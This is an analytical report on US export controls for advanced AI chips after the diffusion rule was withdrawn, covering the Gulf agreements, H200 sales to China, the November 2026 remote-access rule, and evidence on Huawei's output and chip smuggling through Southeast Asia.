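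This answer made sense as policy but was legally awkward, because BIS was enforcing section 742.6, as the diffusion rule had rewritten it, against Chinese-owned buyers but not against anyone else. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), some officials privately disagreed about whether their own policy had opened a gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

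BIS removed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after announcing its rescission. BIS said in the new regulation that the old rule "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. BIS deleted the first-tier and small-purchase exceptions and the worldwide licence, according to Holland & Knight. It also ended the approval programme for data centres.

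## What replaced the rule?

The Trump administration never issued the much simpler replacement that Commerce had promised in May 2025. Instead, it issued guidance for sellers, made agreements with two Gulf states, opened a route for some sales to China, and drafted a general rule that it then withdrew. Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Four months later, BIS published the remote-access rule, which came closer to a replacement than any of the earlier measures.

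In the meantime, exporters were again subject to the 2023 controls, which covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The controls also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published three pieces of guidance on the day it announced the rescission. They described transactions that might already be illegal and left companies to check for them, but set no limits on quantity.

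Part of what replaced the rule was guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS presumed that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had required US permission and that nobody had obtained it. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly uses, finances or services such a chip breaks US law. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concluded that the guidance effectively banned both foreigners and Americans from dealing in these chips, and that no licence exception could help. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says more mildly that using the chips "risks violating" the EAR and that buyers should ask the supplier to confirm that it has every permit. Commerce also softened its press release within days. Even on the milder reading, a Malaysian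 data centre company that also wanted Nvidia chips had a good reason to avoid Huawei's.

BIS also warned chip sellers about supplying cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers. Sellers had to treat such training as a sign that the chips might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign cloud company that trained a model capable of supporting those uses risked being added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US items. The warning depended on the model's purpose. If a Chinese retailer had rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant, for example, the seller could have resolved the concern and shipped the chips.

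The remaining guidance listed signs of diversion and the checks BIS expected sellers to make. Crowell & Moring warned that BIS might punish a violation more severely if the company had not adopted these checks. But BIS would still learn of most sales only if someone reported them, the problem it had designed the worldwide licence to fix.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on AI cooperation in May 2025, within days of the rescission announcement. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Under the diffusion rule, the United States had asked governments for promises about policy, but never for investment.

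Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to US companies building there. By CSIS's figures, one GB300, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025, is equivalent to about 3.8 H100s. If all 500,000 were GB300s, the UAE would receive about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year. The diffusion rule's limit was 50,000 over three years for all ordinary licences in a country combined.

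The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That was somewhat more than the 100,000 H100-equivalents the diffusion rule would have allowed an approved national company at that point. Commerce said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but described these only in general terms. Saudi Arabia had also made a general pledge to invest heavily in the United States but, unlike the UAE, had not committed to match its data centres with investment there.

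#### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS turned the UAE agreement into a regulation in July 2026. It justified the rule as much by the US alliance with the UAE as by chip security, citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its own export control system (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

BIS removed the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4, two of its lists of concern, and added it to A:5, a list of close partners. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips in the UAE, but exempted the recipients it named in a new Supplement No. 8:

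- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The regulation sets no limit on how many chips these recipients can import. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become US companies by the April deadline. If they do not, they will have to apply to keep their status. Under the diffusion rule, BIS had also favoured companies based on where they were headquartered, but it had not invited foreign companies to become US companies.

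Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another UAE company.

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to check compliance. The regulation does not require the chip counts, outside assessors or protected server rooms that approved companies needed under the diffusion rule. The agreement or the companies' licences may contain such terms, but outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

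The July rule did not change the position of Saudi Arabia, which was also in Group D:4. Humain therefore still depended on individual licences.

### H200 chips for China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy towards China, the country the diffusion rule was most meant to exclude. It moved some chips bound for users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and they must already have been on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

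The new review policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached several conditions, some of which do more to protect US customers than national security. An applicant has to show that its exports will not delay any US order or use factory capacity needed for US buyers. The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, up to 500,000 could go to China. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is ten times what the diffusion rule would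 have let all ordinary licence applicants in Poland share. BIS can still refuse any application below the 50% limit.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory located and headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample it selects from a batch instead of every chip. Testing would reveal a chip more powerful than the licence allows, but not what happens to the chips in China.

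BIS relies on the buyer's physical security and customer screening, which the applicant must describe. The applicant must also confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will have remote access, and list any planned cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it did not say how it would verify a Chinese cloud company's customer list from abroad.

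### The withdrawn draft of early 2026

Early in 2026 the administration also worked on a general rule that would have based requirements on the size of a purchase instead of country tiers. The thresholds were 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, or about 3,800 and 760,000 H100-equivalents. Press reports described a simple review for purchases below the lower threshold, closer vetting above it, and, for the largest projects, host government commitments that included security and investment in the United States.

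The draft would have kept two ideas from the diffusion rule: a light procedure for small buyers and a role for governments in large deployments. Its lower threshold was more than twice the diffusion rule's small-purchase allowance, and its upper threshold was far more than any single company in a second-tier country could have installed under the old limits. The draft would therefore have been looser on quantity, but it would again have given BIS a say in sales to friendly countries, which chip companies had fought in 2025. The administration withdrew the draft in March.

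### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Vanguard USA notes that the rule came days after a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of Nvidia's customers. The rule mainly targeted the rental of foreign chips by Chinese companies. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

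Mint is only partly right to attribute this opening to the shelving of the diffusion rule. Chinese companies could already rent foreign chips before 2025, and the diffusion rule would have restricted rental mainly for training the largest closed models. The November rule covers far smaller amounts of computing power, and it covers running models as well as training them.

#### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

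An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS again applies its headquarters test (National Law Review, 2026) and reviews applications case by case.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s or 200 GB300s. WilmerHale calls it notably low and notes that the diffusion rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could still do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

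BIS adds together the chips that all covered companies can access at a data centre, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold. BIS also combines "linked data centers", which share workloads over a network, so a cloud company cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could use them for separate tasks, but not for one large training run unless the sites were linked. BIS can close such gaps one at a time by informing a company that particular shipments need a licence.

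The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Japanese data centre rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company, which then asks for another 200. The total would be 12.6 million TPP, so the data centre would need a US licence before agreeing, even if it had bought the chips years earlier. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

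According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble also covers indirect access, where a customer from outside the D:5 countries trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. Read literally, this could include a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a Chinese company access to its chatbot. The diffusion rule did not restrict that kind of service, so the difference matters for ordinary AI businesses.

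If the exporter files a report, BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. An online retailer from China can therefore keep using foreign chips to decide which shoes to show a customer. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

#### Checks on customers

BIS made sellers responsible for finding out who uses the chips. A seller must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies or people from D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must also tell the buyer that switching to such a use later would require permission.

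A reexporter cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into foreign servers. The EAR's de minimis rules normally exempt some foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but BIS disallowed that exemption for anyone who knows the product will go to a restricted use.

Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have vetted large data centre companies itself and counted their chips twice a year. It now depends more on sellers to check buyers, and they must weigh the risk of a penalty for asking too little against losing the sale by asking too much. BIS also put pressure on governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status.

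#### Arrangements that already existed

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to D:5 companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls more than 12 million TPP a reasonable reading.

The data centres have to obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one. Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves open what happens to a company whose application is still pending at the deadline. BIS threatened such data centres with "future export restrictions", and Mint also mentions fines and criminal charges.

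The deadline replaced the more lenient policy of May 2026, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced only "until further notice".

#### Five more countries

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. BIS considers the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

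The requirement does not apply to recipients headquartered in the United States or owned by a US parent, provided that the supplier files monthly reports naming the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft could therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian university would generally need one for eight H100s. The diffusion rule would have let the university buy about 1,700 a year, and would have capped Microsoft's computing power in Malaysia at 7% of its total.

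The table shows the position since 19 November for the most powerful chips, before the separate data centre control is considered.

| Destination | Licence needed? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for H200-class exports that meet the January conditions, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Other D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Groups D:1 and D:4, except close partners | Yes | Presumption of approval |
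| UAE | Yes, except for recipients in Supplement No. 8 | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| Elsewhere, including Germany, Poland and India | No, unless the buyer has a parent in D:5 or Macau | – |

Singapore thus faces a less favourable review policy than countries on two of BIS's older lists of concern.

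#### Was the UAE requirement new?

The law firm Holland & Knight lists the UAE provision as a new licence requirement, while A&O Shearman and Legal 500 treat it as a continuation of the July arrangement.

The disagreement stems from the July rule, which moved the UAE out of Group D:4 and so out of the older licence requirement for D:4 countries. BIS still required licences to export the most powerful chips to the UAE by enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement there, although it was ignoring that requirement for most other countries. Once the November rule deleted the worldwide requirement, BIS had to name the UAE in the text to keep requiring those licences. The wording is new, but exporters to the UAE already needed the licences. The recipients in Supplement No. 8 keep their exemption, though they are subject to the new control on data centres with Chinese customers.

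Holland & Knight's 1 December account mentions no amendment to the rule since publication. BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was none of these. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

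BIS answers that the rule controls the hardware. A data centre that starts renting chips to a Chinese company changes the chips' use, and the EAR already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. This argument works best for new shipments and new customers, and is weaker for a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 without changing anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence for such existing services would lift.

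BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access through cloud services. Congress has not passed it. Opponents can argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that power. BIS could reply that the bill would regulate remote access directly, whereas the new rule regulates where chips go and how their owners use them.

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with a parent in China. BIS's most contested claim is that this requirement always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS now says companies in violation should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this interpretation as a retroactive ban. BIS's earlier guidance gives the critics some support. In May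 2025, it treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of certain dangerous uses. In May 2026, its guidance on the 2023 requirement discussed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but not chips rented by Chinese companies.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. If BIS did not want the rule, it may enforce it less vigorously, though the rule's origin does not make it invalid.

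### What BIS removed and what it kept

The remote-access rule deleted the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement, License Exceptions AIA and LPP, and validated end user status for data centres. The location limits for cloud companies and the security conditions of Supplement No. 10 ended with that status. BIS also deleted ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for model weights.

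The replacement kept License Exception ACM for chip manufacturing, the older validated end user programme for other goods, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Without that reach, a server assembled in Mexico around a Taiwanese-made chip might have fallen outside US jurisdiction, and the new control on data centres would have been easy to avoid.

BIS tightened the controls on chip factories in the same rule. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel because they cannot qualify as authorised and must obtain approval.

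### Are closed weights still controlled?

No US export control now applies specifically to closed model weights, however large the training run. A developer can send the weights of its most advanced model to a bank in Lisbon or Mumbai without the licence that ECCN 4E091 would have required, and the EAR no longer set a security standard for the building where the bank stores them.

General export law still applies. Unpublished software and technology from the United States remain subject to the EAR even if the control list has no entry for them. A developer would need a licence to send weights to a company on the Entity List, to most users in a fully embargoed country such as Iran, or to anyone it knew would use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These controls depend on the recipient and the purpose. A developer would apparently not need a licence to send a frontier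 model's weights to a private Chinese company with no such connections, although an exporter would need one to sell that company an H100 to run them.

The January 2026 rule on China contains a narrower restriction. If a buyer of H200-class chips rents them out, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS permits it. The condition covers models of any size, including those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But it applies only to chips licensed under that rule, and it relies on Chinese customers keeping a promise that US officials cannot easily check.

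Removing ECCN 4E091 changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced it. Developers still have commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret, and most sell access through APIs instead. But each developer now decides for itself whether to keep its weights secret.

### The three approaches compared

| | Diffusion rule | Gulf agreements | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Worldwide regulation, never enforced | Agreements between governments, company licences and a 2026 regulation for the UAE | Worldwide regulation, in force since 19 November 2026 |
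| Whose access it governs | Mainly companies from outside the first tier | Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Companies from D:5 and Macau anywhere, and most buyers in five other countries |
| Quantity of chips | About 50,000 H100s per second-tier country under ordinary licences, with more for approved companies | About 133,000 H100-equivalents each for G42 and Humain in 2025; no limit for listed UAE recipients since July 2026 | No country limits; data centres need a licence to give D:5 companies access to more than about 750 H100s |
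| What the US asked in return | Security measures from companies and policy assurances from governments | Investment in the United States, closer security rules and company conditions that are largely unpublished | Information about customers and cooperation on enforcement |
| Main checks | Vetting by BIS, outside assessors and twice-yearly chip counts | Licence conditions, a BIS officer in the UAE and local authorities | Checks by sellers and data centres, with monthly reports on US-owned recipients in the five countries |
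| US cloud companies | At least half of their computing power at home and at most 7% in any second-tier country | Licence-free access for eight named companies in the UAE | Exempt from the five-country licence, but not from the data centre control |
| Closed weights | Licence above 10^26 operations, with a moving threshold | No specific control in the UAE regulation | Specific control removed |

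## Would the limits have kept chips from outsiders?

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so the evidence on whether it would have worked is indirect. It comes from companies' building plans, estimates of Chinese chip production, smuggling investigations and reports about who rents chips in Southeast Asia. BIS wanted to limit how many chips companies in second-tier countries could own and to keep the best chips from Chinese companies altogether, and the rule could have achieved either aim without the other.

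### Planned data centres in the second tier

The limits would have constrained only buyers who wanted more chips than the limits allowed. Buyers in several second-tier countries clearly did. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing power by region, lists announced sites of a gigawatt (GW) or more in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, totaling 16 GW.

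The table compares these plans with the limits, assuming that each GB300 chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. A 1 GW site could then hold around 500,000 GB300s, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows how many companies with national (NVEU) approval would have been needed to own the chips in each plan, at the 2027 limit of 320,000 H100-equivalents per company.

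| Country | Announced sites | H100-equivalents if full of GB300s | Multiple of the country's licence limit | NVEU companies needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UAE | 5 GW | 9.5 million | 190 | 30 |
| India | 5 GW | 9.5 million | 190 | 30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 6.7 million | 133 | 21 |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 4.8 million | 95 | 15 |

Companies will not finish all of these announced projects. Filling all 16 GW would take about 30 million H100-equivalents, while the research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million to the whole world in 2026. The rule's published limits ran only to the end of 2027, and BIS could have raised them later. But even one finished 1 GW site would have needed six times as many chips as a single NVEU could own.

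US cloud companies could not easily have filled the gap. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building the UAE campus, and several US companies will help operate it, according to the developers' announcement quoted in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers. Under universal (UVEU) approval, each US company could have put up to 7% of its computing power in the UAE. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, so its limit for the UAE would have been about 350,000. The five largest US cloud companies together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Seven percent of that would have filled about half of a 1 GW site.

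ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the November 2026 rule, counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Nearly all of the capacity it tracks is in Johor. The ten-month increase was about 14 times what BIS would have licensed for one country over three years, but three NVEUs could legally have owned that much by the end of 2026, at 270,000 each. BIS's decisions on a few large applicants would therefore have mattered far more than the country limit.

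Some buyers seem to have expected the limits to restrict their purchases. Tom's Hardware reported a 366% rise in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia in March 2025 and linked it to the compliance date in May. Companies were also expecting new US tariffs on chips, so the rule may not have been the only reason. If BIS had gone ahead with the rule, buying early might have helped little, because BIS planned to count shipments from 1 January onward against the limits.

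The limits would probably not have reduced Nvidia's total sales by much. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis noted that most existing and planned AI data centres were in first-tier countries. It expected the rule to shift chips to those countries, or to US cloud companies operating abroad, more than it reduced total shipments. Epoch AI's customs records fit this view, since 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

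CSIS objected that such totals grossly understate the damage to economies like Malaysia, which was on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Both points can be true, because a project that is a tiny part of Nvidia's market may be most of what its developer in Johor owns.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

The chip companies argued that buyers who were refused American chips would buy Chinese ones. CSIS feared, more broadly, that the rule would help create the rival it was meant to prevent, a Chinese "stack" of chips, software and open models that other countries could adopt together. Other analysts replied that Huawei could not make enough chips.

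The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) tested this with assumptions that favoured Huawei. It supposed that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's chips would have provided only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output and the power of each of its chips grow faster.

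Epoch AI later made its own estimates, which also put Huawei's output for 2025 at 800,000 chips, and reached much the same conclusion:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's share for 2026 is just under 4%, and Epoch AI puts it no higher than 6% even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges. If Huawei exported every chip it made that year, it could supply less than half the computing power of a single 1 GW site filled with GB300s.

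Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by joining more chips into one fast system, with 384 chips in its CloudMatrix 384 compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. This helps a buyer with plenty of chips and electricity, but it uses up Huawei's limited production faster.

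The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining foreign stock in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, a year beyond the period covered by the diffusion rule's published limits.

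Chinese companies wanted more chips than Huawei could make. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026. Measured in H100-equivalents, that was more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

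Prices also suggest strong demand for chips in China. Buyers there sometimes paid smugglers one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for Nvidia hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). With such demand at home, Huawei would have had few chips to spare for Poland or Brazil unless the Chinese government had told it to put foreign customers first.

There is little evidence of foreign purchases. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode is weak evidence either way, because second-tier buyers could still get Nvidia chips and had little reason to look elsewhere. The production figures are better evidence, because Huawei's output would have limited its exports regardless of demand.

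Scarcity also weakens the argument about lost revenue. When the Institute for Progress (IFP) opposed sales of a newer Nvidia chip to China, it argued that if demand exceeds manufacturing capacity, every chip sold to one customer is unavailable to another. The same applies to the diffusion rule, because Nvidia could probably have sold the chips the rule withheld from India to buyers in Texas or Japan.

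The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore favours the analysts for the years the limits covered. The industry has a better case over a longer period and for some uses. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Huawei chip provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which can matter more for running a finished model. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 73 times Huawei's usable memory supply in 2026 but 11 times in 2028. A country that felt cut off in 2025 might have started adapting its software for Huawei's chips then but not bought them in quantity until years later.

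CSIS's worry about open models doesn't depend on Huawei, because a company in Jakarta can run a Chinese open model on American chips. Resentment of the rule might have encouraged it to do so.

### Smuggling through third countries

Smuggling estimates cover restricted chips that someone physically moved into China. They are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few public records.

The Washington think tank CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one handled. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Its central estimate was 140,000 chips, equivalent to, for example, 80 sellers handling 1,750 each, and its 90% range was about 20,000 to 800,000. Despite this fortyfold range, CNAS concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become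 a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine US controls significantly.

*Diversion and resale* extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. For the first, which started from exports, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists had found a quarter of the smuggled chips. For the second, which started from the Chinese market, it updated CNAS's calculation of sellers and volumes.

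| Method | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips leaving legitimate supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered rates from 10% to 80%, and the lower rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one for the same number of known cases. The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway.

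Trade statistics also hint at chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons.

#### Two large cases

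Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. Courts have not yet established either.

The larger one, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the front company's orders went there, because the company could not store or use so many machines.

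The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 were smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China.

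By November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade minister said there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, but his ministry then denied having cleared the company, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Singapore's authorities complained that the United States gave them limited help in their own investigation in 2025.

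Prosecutors have had more success with smaller cases. In one, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global reached China. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips from California through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

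#### Which smugglers would the rule have stopped?

The diffusion rule would have made operations as large as these two much harder. The front company in the Supermicro case allegedly received almost three times as many H100-equivalents as BIS would have licensed for a whole second-tier country. It would have needed NVEU status for that many, and a company with nowhere to put its servers would have struggled to pass BIS's vetting.

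Megaspeed would have faced questions about its owners and customers before building up such a large stock. As an NVEU, it would also have had to report its chips twice a year. BIS could have compared those reports with the sellers' records and noticed a gap of 50,000 chips within months. A dishonest company could have reported chips it no longer had, so BIS would still have needed to send inspectors.

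Small shipments would mostly have got through. C4ADS traced 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000, which would buy roughly ten H100s. Under the small-purchase exception (LPP), a second-tier buyer could have received 170 times as many in a year without a licence. Sending the chips on to China would still have been illegal, as it was before the rule.

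A recent case shows a weakness in this exception. At the end of November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally sent a rack of 72 GB300s, later found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said that it had obtained every permit it needed and that its customer had signed a promise not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The rack amounts to about 270 H100-equivalents, well within the annual LPP allowance. Because the shipment exceeded 200 H100-equivalents, Gigabyte would have had to notify BIS in advance. It would also have had to collect another signed certificate. BIS would have known the buyer's name, but a buyer willing to break its promise to Gigabyte could also have signed a false certificate.

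Smugglers could also have adapted. Moving the Supermicro quantity under LPP would have taken 83 separate buyers, each using a full year's allowance. Shell companies set up for this purpose would have had to hide their common owner from BIS. Setting up a company in a first-tier country might have been easier. A company in Japan with no visible foreign parent could have bought 10,000 H100s under License Exception AIA, and the seller would not have had to send BIS the company's certificate. The lower LPP limit that Anthropic requested would have further restricted small shipments but would not have affected first-tier purchases.

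The rule might have helped most by giving officials a record of who had the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Under the rule, BIS would have received licence applications from large buyers in second-tier countries and certificates from small ones, but these would have helped Malaysia only if BIS had shared them.

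The diffusion rule focused on buyers and contained little about freight, so local customs officers would still have had to catch smuggled shipments. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send advanced American chips out of the country. Officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, both falsely declared as ordinary components. The customs department believes that one syndicate was behind five such attempts, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends more safeguards for shipping, including certified chip distributors, approved freight companies and digital shipping documents.

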